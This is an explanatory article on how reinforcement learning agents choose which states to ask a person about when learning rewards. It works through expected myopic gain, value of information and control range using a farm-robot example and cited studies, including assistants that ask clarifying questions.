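# Choosing Which States to Ask About When an Agent Learns Its Reward

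## Agents that must ask for their rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to choose actions that collect as much reward as possible. A reward is a number that measures how good it is to be in a given situation. Most of the theory assumes the agent can see these numbers. When it can't, it can make a reward query, which means asking a person what the reward is in one situation. Answering takes effort, so the agent has to choose its questions carefully.

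Suppose a farmer sends a robot out from the farm gate each morning. The robot knows that one track leads to the orchard and another to the pond, that both are muddy, and how often it slides onto the wrong one, but it does not know what the farmer wants. Standing in the orchard keeps birds off the fruit, while standing by the pond might protect a pump or might frighten nesting ducks. The farmer will put up with only a question or two before the robot leaves.

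Researchers began studying this problem in roughly its present form around 2009 and 2010. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012; first presented in 2009) treated learning rewards as a matter of interviewing a person, much as decision analysts elicit preferences. A full specification needs a number for every situation, and people find it very hard to put exact numbers on how strongly they prefer things. In 2010, *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain*, by Cohn, Maxim and colleagues, considered agents such as a robotic vehicle whose operator is too tired or distracted to volunteer everything it needs to know, so the vehicle must decide when to ask and what to ask. Their rule, expected myopic gain, values each question as if the agent would learn nothing more after the answer.

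Reliable human feedback remains expensive even though a language model can easily produce billions of tokens, as Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues point out in *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025). They add that checking one candidate drug molecule takes weeks of laboratory work and thousands of dollars. Mercor, a startup that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than US$4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Roboticists face the same problem with a single user. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) penalises every query for the time and attention it takes from the person. Merker, Walker and Bobu, in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), aim a robot's questions at the features that the person's earlier teaching left unclear. In simulation, this beat the standard method by up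 to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions.

### States, policies and expected visits

The usual model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Its *states* are the situations the agent can be in, here the gate, the orchard and the pond. Its *actions* are the choices available in each state. At the gate, the robot can head for the orchard or the pond. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state after each action. Suppose the robot reaches the place it heads for with probability 0.8 and slides to the other with probability 0.2. It then stays permanently in the place it reached. Each state s also has a reward r(s).

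A *policy* is a rule that specifies which action to take in each state. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. The *return* of a policy is the total discounted reward that an agent collects on average by following it.

The return is easiest to compute by counting visits first, with each visit discounted by γ = 0.9 per step. The robot is at the gate only at time zero, and that visit counts as 1. After that it is always in the orchard or at the pond, and those later steps have a combined weight of 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. If the robot heads for the orchard, 80% of that weight goes to the orchard and 20% to the pond, which gives 7.2 and 1.8. These discounted counts are the policy's *expected visits*, written d(s).

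| Policy | Gate | Orchard | Pond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head for the orchard | 1 | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| Head for the pond | 1 | 1.8 | 7.2 |

Each row adds up to 10, which is 1/(1 − γ). The literature also uses the names occupancy and visitation frequency, and some authors, such as Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, multiply through by 1 − γ so that the visits add up to one. The return is then a weighted sum:

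return = Σ d(s) · r(s), summed over all states s.

If the gate is worth 0, the orchard 1 and the pond −2, heading for the orchard returns 7.2 − 3.6 = 3.6, and heading for the pond returns 1.8 − 14.4 = −12.6.

### Planning with the average reward

Each reward appears in that sum only once, multiplied by a number that depends only on the policy and the transitions. The return is therefore linear in the rewards, which makes reward uncertainty much easier to handle than it looks.

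Suppose the robot is sure that the gate is worth 0 and the orchard is worth 1, but is unsure about the pond. With probability 0.4 the pump matters and the pond is worth 5; with probability 0.6 the ducks matter and it is worth −2. Heading for the orchard returns 16.2 in the pump case and 3.6 in the duck case, which averages to 8.64. Heading for the pond returns 37.8 in the pump case and −12.6 in the duck case, which averages to 7.56. The robot can get the same two averages with less arithmetic by planning as if the pond were worth its mean reward, 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.8. Heading for the orchard is better because its reward of 1 is higher than the pond's mean reward of 0.8.

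In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir proved that, for known transitions and any probability distribution over rewards, the policy that is optimal for the mean reward also has the highest expected return. This follows because a policy's return, Σ d(s) r(s), is linear in the rewards, so its average is Σ d(s) times the average of r(s). The same policy also minimises the expected shortfall against an agent that knew the true rewards, because the informed agent's return does not depend on what the uncertain agent does. An agent with a thousand candidate reward functions therefore has to solve only one planning problem, using their mean. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) relies on the same result.

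The result assumes that the transition probabilities are known. Cohn and colleagues note that when they are unknown, the result still holds on maps without loops but becomes an approximation if the agent can return to a state. The error can be large. For example, an agent might stay in a state at each step with an unknown probability that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. With γ = 0.9, the expected discounted number of visits is 1 or 10, which averages 5.5, but using the mean probability of one half gives about 1.8.

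It also assumes that the agent will learn nothing more. If the farm robot could see the pond's reward on arrival and then leave, visiting the pond might be worth the risk.

Averaging over the possible rewards also requires the agent to have probabilities for them. Regan and Boutilier assume only that each reward lies within known bounds, and look for the policy with *minimax regret*, the smallest worst-case loss over all the rewards still possible. On the farm, heading for the orchard loses 21.6 if the pump matters, and heading for the pond loses 16.2 if the ducks do. A robot that had to pick one of the two by this criterion would go to the pond, whereas the mean reward favors the orchard. (Choosing the orchard with probability 3/7 and the pond otherwise is better still, with a worst-case expected loss of about 9.3.) The mean-reward policy is right for an agent that trusts its probabilities,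 but an agent with no basis for them may reasonably prefer a guaranteed limit on its loss.

### Kinds of question

In the reward queries that Cohn and colleagues study, the agent names any state on the map, and the operator replies with the reward there, or with the distribution of rewards if it varies. Their agent holds a separate belief about each state, so learning the reward at the pond doesn't change its belief about the orchard. In other models, an answer about one state can change the agent's beliefs about others. The model in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) assumes that similar states tend to have similar rewards, and it allows for noisy answers. Regan and Boutilier use a simpler query, in which the person only says whether a reward is at least some number b.

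An agent can instead ask for *the right action*. If the robot asks "What should I do at the gate?", the farmer might reply "head for the pond", which settles this morning's trip. But the reply depends on both the farmer's wishes and the state of the tracks, so if the tracks change the robot has to ask again. Cohn and colleagues raise a further objection to methods that ask for actions without a model of what actions lead to. In a state where every action has the same result, asking which one to take is useless, yet an agent with no model may ask because it is unsure what to do. An agent that works out consequences would see that no answer could change its behaviour.

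A *demonstration* is longer because the person shows how to carry out the task from some starting point. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has the agent choose the starting state. To infer rewards from behaviour, the agent needs an assumption about how people act. Ramachandran and Amir assume that a person's chance of taking an action grows exponentially with its long-term value. In *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues stress that this step is a weak point because many combinations of goals and planning habits explain the same behaviour. A farmer who walks past the pond may dislike it, or may have forgotten it is there.

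In a *comparison*, the person sees two trajectories (runs through the environment) and says which is better. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses the standard version, where the answer is a single bit. These kinds of question overlap. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) treats demonstrations, emergency stops and corrections as comparisons, since each implies that the person prefers one trajectory to another. Lindner and colleagues define a broad class of questions whose answer is a weighted sum of the rewards of several states, plus noise. This class includes questions about the total reward of a trajectory and some kinds of comparison. A reward query is the simplest member, with all the weight on one state.

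Reward queries are attractive because the agent can use the answer directly in its model. It replaces its guess for r(s) and plans again, without needing a theory of how the operator walks, plans or makes mistakes. But the operator must judge the immediate reward of a state, and Regan and Boutilier warn that people tend to confuse this with the state's long-term value. The farmer may call the gate a fine place to be because the way to the orchard starts there. A robot that records this as a reward for standing at the gate will count the orchard's value twice. Regan and Boutilier's method does not address this problem. They suggest asking people to compare whole policies or trajectories instead, but policies are hard to compare, and trajectories contain irrelevant detail.

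### Why the agent need not learn every reward

An agent wastes questions if it keeps asking about whatever it is most unsure of until little doubt remains. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a robot that collects food for a person and has time for only four moves. It can ask the person to rate a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. Given the walls and the time limit, only two routes could turn out to be best. Both pick up the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn, and can choose a route without learning whether the person likes pears.

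Regan and Boutilier found, in tests on small problems, that an agent can choose good actions while still quite uncertain about its rewards. They first generated 20 random MDPs, each with 10 states, 5 actions and 50 unknown rewards, one for each state-action pair. One strategy always asked about the reward with the widest bounds. The other weighted the width of the bounds by expected visits, under either the current policy or the policy that could outperform it by the most. The visit-weighted strategy reached a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 yes-or-no questions on average, with 67.8% of the original uncertainty about rewards remaining. The widest-bounds strategy cut the uncertainty to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly. In a second test, on sharing computing resources between two servers, the visit-weighted strategy asked about only 12% of 900 state-action pairs and brought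 regret close to zero within 200 questions.

An agent that stops asking early may lack rewards it needs later. Ramachandran and Amir separate learning rewards from learning how to behave, and they note that the reward function is the part that carries over when the environment changes. If someone adds a door that lets the food robot reach the pear, its two answers are no longer enough for it to choose what to do. Sometimes the goal is to learn the rewards themselves, as when a biologist models what an animal wants. But when an agent has one known map and an impatient operator, it isn't worth asking about a reward that cannot affect the agent's choice.

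### Three settings

What the agent may ask about, and when, varies across the literature.

In the simplest of the three settings, used in Cohn and colleagues' basic method and by Regan and Boutilier, the farm robot can ask about *any state before acting*. It can find out what the pond is worth without travelling there, so it faces no trade-off between exploring and doing its job. It only has to weigh how much an answer would improve its policy against the bother to the operator.

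An agent may instead be able to ask only about the state it is in, so it must reach a state before it can ask about it. This restriction makes sense when the person can see things that the agent's description of the state leaves out, because the person then has to look at the actual situation to judge it. In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), the agent decides at each step whether to take a fixed penalty to see the reward for what it has just done. Rewards it doesn't see still count towards its total. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses a related model in which a separate process, the monitor, determines which rewards the agent sees, and some may never be visible.

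In the remaining setting, the agent no longer acts but learns from *recorded data*, a log of states, actions and next states without rewards, and can ask for a limited number of reward labels. Chaudhari and colleagues let the agent choose any recorded states within that limit, however hard they would be to reach again, and judge the choice by the return of the policy it learns from the partly labelled log. Zhang and colleagues fit a reward model to the labels, so each label also affects the agent's estimates for states it did not ask about. Labels cannot fill gaps in the log. For example, if the robot that made the recording never went near the pond, its successor cannot learn how to get there by asking for more labels.

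## What the answer to one question is worth

The farm robot plans to go to the orchard, because the pond's mean reward of 0.8 is below the orchard's 1. Before leaving, it could ask the farmer what the pond is worth. If the farmer replies exactly and truthfully, the robot can work out in advance what it would do after each answer.

| Farmer's answer | Probability | Return, orchard track | Return, pond track | Gain from asking |
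|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pond is worth 5 | 0.4 | 16.2 | 37.8 | 21.6 |
| The pond is worth −2 | 0.6 | 3.6 | −12.6 | 0 |

If the answer is 5, the robot switches to the pond track and collects 37.8, where its old plan would have collected 16.2. If the answer is −2, it goes to the orchard as it would have done anyway and gains nothing. On average the question is worth 0.4 × 21.6 = 8.64. (The robot's expected return without asking is also 8.64, but that is a coincidence.)

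This average is the question's *expected myopic gain* (EMG). For a query q and an answer o, Cohn and colleagues define

gain(q, o) = return of the new best policy − return of the old best policy,

with both returns worked out under the belief the agent holds after hearing o. The expected gain is then

EMG(q) = Σ P(o) · gain(q, o), summed over all possible answers o,

where P(o) is the probability the agent gives to that answer before it asks. An integral replaces the sum if the answer can be any number in a range.

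### Why bad news is not a loss

The gain from an answer is the value of the robot's new policy minus the value of its old one, both judged under the new belief. It can't be negative, because the old policy is still available and the robot drops it only for something at least as good. Cohn and colleagues reject comparing the robot's expectations before and after the answer, because that can give a negative gain to an agent that has only learned something useful. Here the robot expected 8.64 before asking and expects 3.6 after hearing −2, so that comparison would give a gain of −5.04, even though the pond was already worth −2 and the old policy would also have collected 3.6.

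*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows the same thing with a planner that has to blend ingredients for candy when some of the prices in its records are out of date. Learning the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best achievable profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend, so there was no point in asking. Learning the true price of maltose does change the best blend. The paper scores such facts by minimax regret, which doesn't require probabilities. The syrup price scores zero, but without the maltose price, even the safest blend risks losing about 9% of the best profit.

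The tempting comparison does come out right on average. On the farm it gives a gain of 29.16 for the good answer and a loss of 5.04 for the bad one, and 0.4 × 29.16 − 0.6 × 5.04 is again 8.64. Cohn (2016), in *Maximizing Expected Value of Information in Decision Problems*, proves that this always happens. An answer may raise or lower the agent's estimate of its old policy, but these changes cancel out when the agent averages over the answers it expects. The value of a query is therefore also

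expected best return after the answer − best expected return now,

which is easier to compute. The choice still matters when an agent estimates the average from a limited sample of answers. For a question that can't change the plan, the gain is exactly zero in every sample, whereas the tempting version scatters around zero and may come out positive by luck.

### When to ask

Cohn and colleagues give each query a cost C(q). The agent picks the query with the largest EMG(q) − C(q) and asks it only if the expected gain exceeds the cost. If interrupting the farmer costs 3 units of return, the robot should ask about the pond, for a net gain of 5.64. If it costs 10, the robot should set off for the orchard without asking. The method takes the cost as given, in the same units as the return, so someone must first decide how much orchard-guarding a minute of the farmer's time is worth.

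They prove that the rule is optimal under two conditions:

1. The agent can ask exactly one query, in its current state.
2. After the answer it commits to a policy and never changes it.

The proof is short. If the agent's beliefs will never change again, it can do no better than follow the policy with the highest expected return under those beliefs. EMG finds that policy for every possible answer, so the query with the highest net gain is the best single query. The theorem nearly restates the definition and is mainly useful for showing what EMG leaves out. The gain is "myopic" because it ignores the chance that one answer will help the agent choose a better second question, that the agent could wait and ask later, or that the robot will see the pond for itself. Accounting for all future learning means planning over every belief the agent might come to hold, which Cohn and colleagues call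 intractable in all but the simplest cases.

### A maximum of straight lines

The calculation for a reward query about state s depends on one number, the *surprise* x, which is the answer minus the mean reward the agent had assumed. For the pond, x is either 5 − 0.8 = 4.2 or −2 − 0.8 = −2.8. The surprises, weighted by their probabilities, average to zero because the agent started from the mean.

Suppose, as Cohn and colleagues do, that the answer tells the agent nothing about other states. A policy that makes d(s) expected visits to s then has its expected return shifted by d(s)·x, and nothing else changes:

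expected return after the answer = mean return + d(s)·x.

So each policy is a straight line. Its height at x = 0 is the return the agent expected before asking, and its slope is the expected number of visits to the state. The farm has two:

- orchard track: 8.64 + 1.8x
- pond track: 7.56 + 7.2x

On a graph with the surprise running from left to right and the return going up, the orchard line is higher at zero but rises slowly. The pond line is four times as steep and crosses it at x = 0.2, the point where the pond is worth 1, the same as the orchard. To the left of the crossing the orchard line is on top, and to the right the pond line is. Once the robot knows x it takes whichever track is on top, so its return runs along the orchard line as far as 0.2 and then turns sharply upward. Written out for any number of policies, this upper edge is

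g(x) = max over policies of [mean return + d(s)·x].

A maximum of straight lines can bend upward but never downward, which makes g *convex*: a straight segment joining two points on the graph never passes below it. The query is worth

E[g(x)] − g(0),

where E is the average over the possible surprises. On the farm, the segment runs from the point for the bad answer (x = −2.8, return 3.6) to the point for the good answer (x = 4.2, return 37.8). It passes over x = 0 at a height of 17.28, which is the average return if the robot asks. The graph itself is at 8.64 there. The vertical gap, 8.64, is the value of the question.

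By Jensen's inequality, the average of g(x) is never below g at the average x when g is convex. This gives a second proof that a query can't have negative value, and the proof also covers answers that change several beliefs at once. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to questions in ordinary language. The expected reward of any fixed action is linear in the agent's probabilities, so the best available expected reward is again a maximum of linear functions, and therefore convex. The agent benefits from asking only if the answer can change its action.

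A reward query is worthless exactly when one policy is optimal for every possible answer. For each answer, the gain from asking is the distance from the old policy's line up to the top edge. These distances are never negative, so they average to zero only if the old policy is still on top for every answer that could occur. For example, if the pond were worth either −4 or 0, the robot would have no reason to ask which, even if it were quite unsure, because both values are below the orchard's 1. If there is any chance of an answer that makes another policy strictly better, the question has some value, though perhaps not enough to justify asking.

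### Perfect and sample information

So far the farmer's answers have always been correct. Decision analysts call an answer that settles the unknown quantity *perfect information* and one that is only evidence about it *sample information*. Cohn and colleagues assume perfect information, so their agent replaces its belief about the state with the operator's reply, even if the reply contradicts the agent's own experience.

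The formula for sample information is the same, except that x becomes the change in the agent's mean reward after allowing for error in the answer. Suppose the farmer is distracted and gives the right answer, pump or ducks, 80% of the time. The robot hears "pump" with probability 0.44. Hearing "pump" raises its probability that the pump matters from 0.4 to about 0.73 and the pond's mean reward to 3.09, so it switches tracks. If it hears "ducks", the mean falls to −1 and it stays with the orchard. The question is now worth 4.97 instead of 8.64.

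Perfect information is always worth at least as much as a noisy answer to the same question, because an agent with the exact answer could add the noise itself and do just as well. So if the exact answer isn't worth the interruption, a noisy one isn't either.

A noisy answer can also be informative but worth nothing. If the farmer is right 52% of the time, hearing "pump" raises the pond's mean reward to only 0.94, and the robot still prefers the orchard after either answer. A robot that treated the same farmer's answers as certain would lose about 0.17 on average by asking, because it would go to the pond too often when the ducks were nesting. The guarantee that asking never lowers expected reward depends on the agent knowing how reliable the answers are.

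*Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (Vendrov, Lu and colleagues, 2020) handles both cases in a system that recommends products by asking a person which of several items they like best. In the noiseless model, the person always names the item they value most. In the noisy model, the chance of naming an item grows exponentially with its value, and a "temperature" setting controls how erratic the choices are.

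### Computing the value

An agent that knows the transitions can estimate EMG as follows.

1. Draw a possible answer from its current beliefs.
2. Update the mean rewards as if the operator had given that answer.
3. Find the best policy for the new mean rewards and record its return.
4. Repeat for many draws, average the returns, and subtract the best return under the current mean.

Step 3 works because, as the previous section explained, the policy that is best for the mean reward is also best on average. As Cohn notes in the thesis, the policy's return under the mean reward also equals its average return exactly, so the agent doesn't need to test the policy on sampled reward functions. When the transitions are unknown, Cohn and colleagues need that extra sampling. They found that 500 sampled answers were enough for reward queries in their small test problems, and 200 for queries about transitions.

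When only a few answers are possible, the agent can add up one term for each answer instead of sampling. The farm needs two terms, and a reward that can only be 0, 1 or 2 needs three. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method with language models, restricting the assistant to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions so that it can weigh every possible reply.

In a test on a small tree-shaped problem, Cohn and colleagues compared the predicted value of a question about transitions with its actual value. They drew 10,000 complete environments from the agent's prior, answered the question truthfully in each, and measured how much the answer improved the agent's policy. They repeated this ten times and found an average improvement of 0.0202, compared with the 0.0212 predicted using EMG. The close match is good evidence that the sampling works, but little evidence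 about what happens when the prior is wrong, because the test environments came from the agent's prior.

The main obstacle is the amount of planning. The agent must solve an MDP for each answer to each question, so evaluating 1,000 states with 500 sampled answers each means half a million planning problems. The straight lines let the agent skip some of them. If the same policy is best for two different answers about a state, convexity guarantees that it is best for every answer in between. This doesn't reduce the number of states to consider. Vendrov and colleagues face a similar problem with recommendations, where a catalogue of a million items allows about 500 billion questions of the form "do you prefer this one or that one?" They search over imaginary items whose features can vary smoothly, then swap in the nearest real ones.

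### From exploration to assistants

The idea of valuing information by the decisions it improves comes from decision theory and goes back at least to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's book *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). Ronald Howard also wrote about it in 1966. Dearden, Friedman and Andre (2013; first presented in 1999), in *Model based Bayesian Exploration*, applied it to agents that learn by trial and error. An agent that learns the true long-term value of one action gains only if this changes its choice, either because an action it had thought inferior proves to be the best or because its favorite proves worse than the runner-up. The average gain over everything the agent might learn is the value of perfect information about that action. In the paper's method, the agent adds this to the action's expected value as a bonus for exploring, then takes the action with the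 highest total.

Their formula leaves the estimates for all other actions unchanged, which on the farm would overstate the value of an answer. Learning that the pond track is worth 37.8 would appear to gain 37.8 − 8.64 = 29.16, or 11.66 on average. But if the pond track is worth 37.8, the orchard track is worth 16.2, because the robot sometimes slides to the pond anyway, and the true average gain is 8.64. Cohn and colleagues avoid this error by updating the model of the environment and then planning again, which revises the estimates for every action. This also lets the agent ask about any part of the model, including states far from its current one.

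Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use the same reasoning in an assistant called REVOIR, which decides whether to act on an ambiguous request or ask what the user meant. In their question-answering tests, a language model lists five possible meanings and gives each a weight. It then proposes five questions, simulates the user's reply under each meaning, and estimates how good its response would be afterwards. REVOIR asks the best question only if the expected result, minus a penalty for the user's effort in reading and replying, is better than the expected result of acting at once.

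They also tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks in which the user has unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of these preferences. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. On ambiguous factual questions, they compared REVOIR with a version that chose the questions that would most reduce its uncertainty. With a small language model and no chance for users to correct the answer, REVOIR's best score for correctness was 0.55, after an average of 5.6 questions. The other version never scored above 0.54, even with nine questions. When users could correct a wrong answer, the other version's best score was slightly higher, 0.58 against 0.57, but it needed 6.9 questions and corrections, compared with 3.6 for REVOIR. The differences in correctness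 are slight, so the stronger argument for valuing questions by their effect on the answer is that it gives the assistant a way to decide when to stop asking.

Language models don't seem to do this well unprompted. In Tang and colleagues' 43 planning tasks, a person or simulated person knows facts missing from the agent's records. Some of these facts change the best plan, while others sound just as important but don't affect it. Four frontier models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the ones that didn't.

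An explicit calculation still needs a realistic model of how people reply. REVOIR, which can decide to act first and rely on the user to correct it, was tested with simulated users. Tang and colleagues found that when real people replied to a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have fixed it, compared with 7% for a standard simulated user. An assistant that expects people to be as forthcoming as simulated users will overestimate what it can learn from corrections and may ask too few questions before it acts.

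## The agent's control over reaching a state

The farm robot could also ask what the gate is worth. If the farmer replied "100", the robot would expect 100 more from both the orchard track and the pond track, since both start at the gate, and it would still leave for the orchard. Asking about a state can help only if the agent's choices affect how often it visits that state. The *control range* of a state measures this effect as the largest expected number of visits under any policy minus the smallest, which is 1 − 1 = 0 for the gate and 7.2 − 1.8 = 5.4 for the pond.

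### A limit on the value of a question

Suppose again that an answer about state s gives the agent no information about other states. Let the surprise x be the answer minus the mean reward the agent had assumed. Let d₀ be the expected number of visits to s under the agent's old policy, and let d_max and d_min be the maximum and minimum of that number over all policies.

If x is positive, the agent can gain at most (d_max − d₀)·x by switching to a policy that visits s more often. The gain is less than this if the new policy looked worse than the old one before the answer, because the agent gives up that difference when it switches. If x is negative, the agent can gain at most (d₀ − d_min)·|x| by visiting s less often. So the agent gains nothing from a positive x if it already visits s as often as it can, or from a negative x if it already visits s as rarely as it can.

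To average over the answers, let E[x⁺] be the expected positive part of the surprise, which counts x when it is positive and 0 otherwise. Surprises average to zero, so the bad ones have the same total weight as the good ones, and E[x⁺] serves for both:

value of the query ≤ (d_max − d₀)·E[x⁺] + (d₀ − d_min)·E[x⁺] = control range × E[x⁺].

The old policy's visits cancel, so this limit is the same whatever the agent was planning to do.

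For the pond, the surprise is 4.2 with probability 0.4, so E[x⁺] = 1.68 and the limit is 5.4 × 1.68 = 9.07. The true value of the question is 8.64. The difference is 0.4 × 1.08 = 0.43, because the robot switches to the pond track 40% of the time, and before the answer that track looked 1.08 worse than the orchard track. All of the value comes from the good answer, because the robot already planned to visit the pond as little as it could and can't respond to a bad answer by visiting it less.

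If all policies have the same expected return before the answer, switching is free and the query is worth exactly control range × E[x⁺].

Frazier, Powell and Dayanik, in *Online Supplement to “The Knowledge-Gradient Policy for Correlated Normal Beliefs”*, prove the same inequality for a different problem, choosing the best of several alternatives after a limited number of noisy measurements. One measurement can shift the estimates of all the alternatives, each by its own multiple of the same standard normal variable Z. The measurement is worth at most E[Z⁺], about 0.4, times the difference between the largest and smallest multiples. If the alternatives are policies and the measurement is an answer about s, each policy's multiple is proportional to its visits to s, so this difference is proportional to the control range.

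Frazier and colleagues also prove that, under normal beliefs, a measurement has no value only if it shifts every alternative equally. An agent with a normal prior for a reward should therefore put some value, perhaps a tiny one, on asking about any state with a positive control range, because a large enough surprise is always possible. This conclusion does not hold for bounded rewards. The pond in the previous section, whose reward is either −4 or 0, has a control range of 5.4, yet asking about it has no value.

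Computing the control range takes fairly little computation. The agent sets the reward to 1 in state s and 0 everywhere else, then plans for the highest return, which is d_max, and the lowest, which is d_min. For 1,000 states, this requires solving 2,000 planning problems, compared with half a million for simulated answers. The ranges depend only on the starting state and the transitions, so they remain correct as the agent learns about rewards. An agent can use them to discard any question whose limit is below its cost, or below the value of a question it has already worked out in full.

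### A tree with four leaves

Cohn and colleagues tested their method on a small tree. The agent starts in state 0, moves to state 1 or 2, and then moves to one of four leaves, numbered 3 to 6 from left to right. It has two actions at each fork. One appears to go left with probability 0.9 and the other right with probability 0.8, although the paper's notation leaves some doubt about the direction of the second.

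An agent that tries to go left twice reaches leaf 3 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If it tries to go right both times, it still slips left twice and reaches leaf 3 with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The control range of leaf 3 is therefore 0.81 − 0.04 = 0.77. Suppose each leaf is worth 0 or 2 with equal probability. The mean is 1, the surprise x is +1 or −1, and E[x⁺] is 0.5. Every policy ends at exactly one leaf, so all policies have the same expected reward before any question is asked, and the formula gives the exact value of each question.

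| Leaf | Route | Most visits | Fewest visits | Control range | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | left, left | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.385 |
| 4 | left, right | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 5 | right, left | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 6 | right, right | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.315 |

Cohn and colleagues also find that leaf 3 is the best one to ask about because, they explain, the agent has the most control over both reaching it if the reward is high and avoiding it if the reward is low. On the inferred reading, however, leaf 3 is the hardest leaf to avoid completely, since the agent lands there at least 4% of the time, compared with 1% for leaf 6. Leaf 3 is still the best choice because the agent can vary how often it lands there more than it can for any other leaf.

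In the experiment, asking the question with the highest expected myopic gain improved the agent's return by 0.0576 on average, and asking a random question improved it by 0.0530. Asking the single question that was best in hindsight across all the sampled worlds improved the return by 0.0586. Choosing the most useful question separately for each world, with full knowledge of that world, improved it by 0.127.

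These scores can't be compared directly with the values in the table, because the prior is different. In the experiment, each leaf pays 0, 1 or 2 with unknown probabilities, and the operator's answer gives those probabilities. (The prior doesn't seem to be the whole difference. With a uniform prior over those probabilities, the formula gives 0.128 for leaf 3, about twice the reported score, so something else in the set-up, perhaps discounting, must also have shrunk the numbers.)

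Taking ratios cancels any common scaling factor. The random question scored 92% as much as the chosen one. In the table, the average control range is 0.70, which is 91% of leaf 3's. If both actions leaned left, the ranges would be 0.17, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.03, and the average would be only 59% of the largest. The scores therefore fit the left-and-right reading better, provided that the random questions were all about leaves.

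The agent gains little here by choosing its question well, because it has similar control over each of the four leaves. The all-knowing chooser does more than twice as well, but only because it knows beforehand which question will get a useful answer.

### States the agent cannot avoid

An *unavoidable state* has the same expected visits under every policy, so its control range is zero. Krueger and colleagues give the starting board in chess as an example, since it occurs exactly once in every game. They conclude that an agent should never query states that are unavoidable or hard to avoid under any policy.

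For strictly unavoidable states, this follows from the bound if the answer gives no information about other rewards. The state's reward adds the same amount to every policy's return, however unsure the agent is about it. An agent trying to learn the whole reward function might well ask about such a state. In *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Schulze and Evans (2018) contrast their agent, which seeks information about the best policy, with earlier agents that seek information about the true reward.

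Extending the rule to states that are merely hard to avoid is riskier, because asking about a state the agent has little control over reaching can still be valuable if the stakes are large. Suppose an agent passes through a state between 95% and 100% of the time, depending on its policy. If the state is worth −1,000 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, then E[x⁺] is 90 and the question could be worth up to 0.05 × 90 = 4.5. That is more than ten times the value of asking about leaf 3.

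States that the agent can never reach also have a control range of zero. *Structured Reachability Analysis for Markov Decision Processes* (Boutilier, Brafman and Geib, 1998) describes a method for finding them from the starting conditions. In one example, a workshop makes parts P4 and P5 and assembles them into P6, which earns a reward of 5. If there is material for only one of the two parts, the workshop can make either part but not both, so it can never assemble P6. The planner can then drop P6's assembly from its model and has no reason to ask whether 5 is the right reward. The method works with facts such as "P4 is ready" and with combinations of facts that can't hold together, so it doesn't have to list every state.

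### Experiments on skipping unavoidable states

Krueger and colleagues tested their advice with agents that pay to see the reward for what they have just done. The rewards are noisy, so an agent may want to pay for the same one several times. One family of rules sets the number of times N that the agent will pay to see the reward in a given state:

N = k × episodes remaining × value of knowing the reward ÷ cost of a query.

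An episode is one run from the start, and k controls how readily the agent asks. With k = 1, a query cost of 1, and 4,096 episodes left, an agent that expects to gain 0.01 per episode from knowing a reward will ask roughly 41 times, or roughly 4 times if the cost is 10. Knowing the reward of an unavoidable state has zero value, so the agent won't ask about it. A "greedy" version of the rule compares the current agent with one that knows one more reward. An "omniscient" version compares an agent that knows every reward except this one with an agent that knows them all.

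The main alternatives to these rules didn't value each state separately. Two baselines used hand-tuned query limits. One allowed 25 queries per state, and the other allowed the same total to be spread freely across states. Another method simulated how well different values of N would perform over the remaining episodes, then used the best N for every state.

They compared the rules in three environments, each for 4,096 episodes and with query costs of 1 and 10:

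- In the "long-Y", of length 10, the agent follows a single path that splits only at the end, so just the last two states are worth asking about.
- The "chain", also of length 10, has a reward only at its far end.
- The gridworld has 16 squares, with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 along the diagonal and 0 elsewhere.

The value-of-information rules did better than the simulation-based methods in the long-Y because they didn't query states on the shared path. In the chain, the simulation-based methods did better. The value-of-information rules collected more reward there, but they made so many more queries that the penalty for querying outweighed the gain. Results in the gridworld were similar. Presumably, leaving states out saved fewer queries in these two environments, so errors in the number of queries mattered more.

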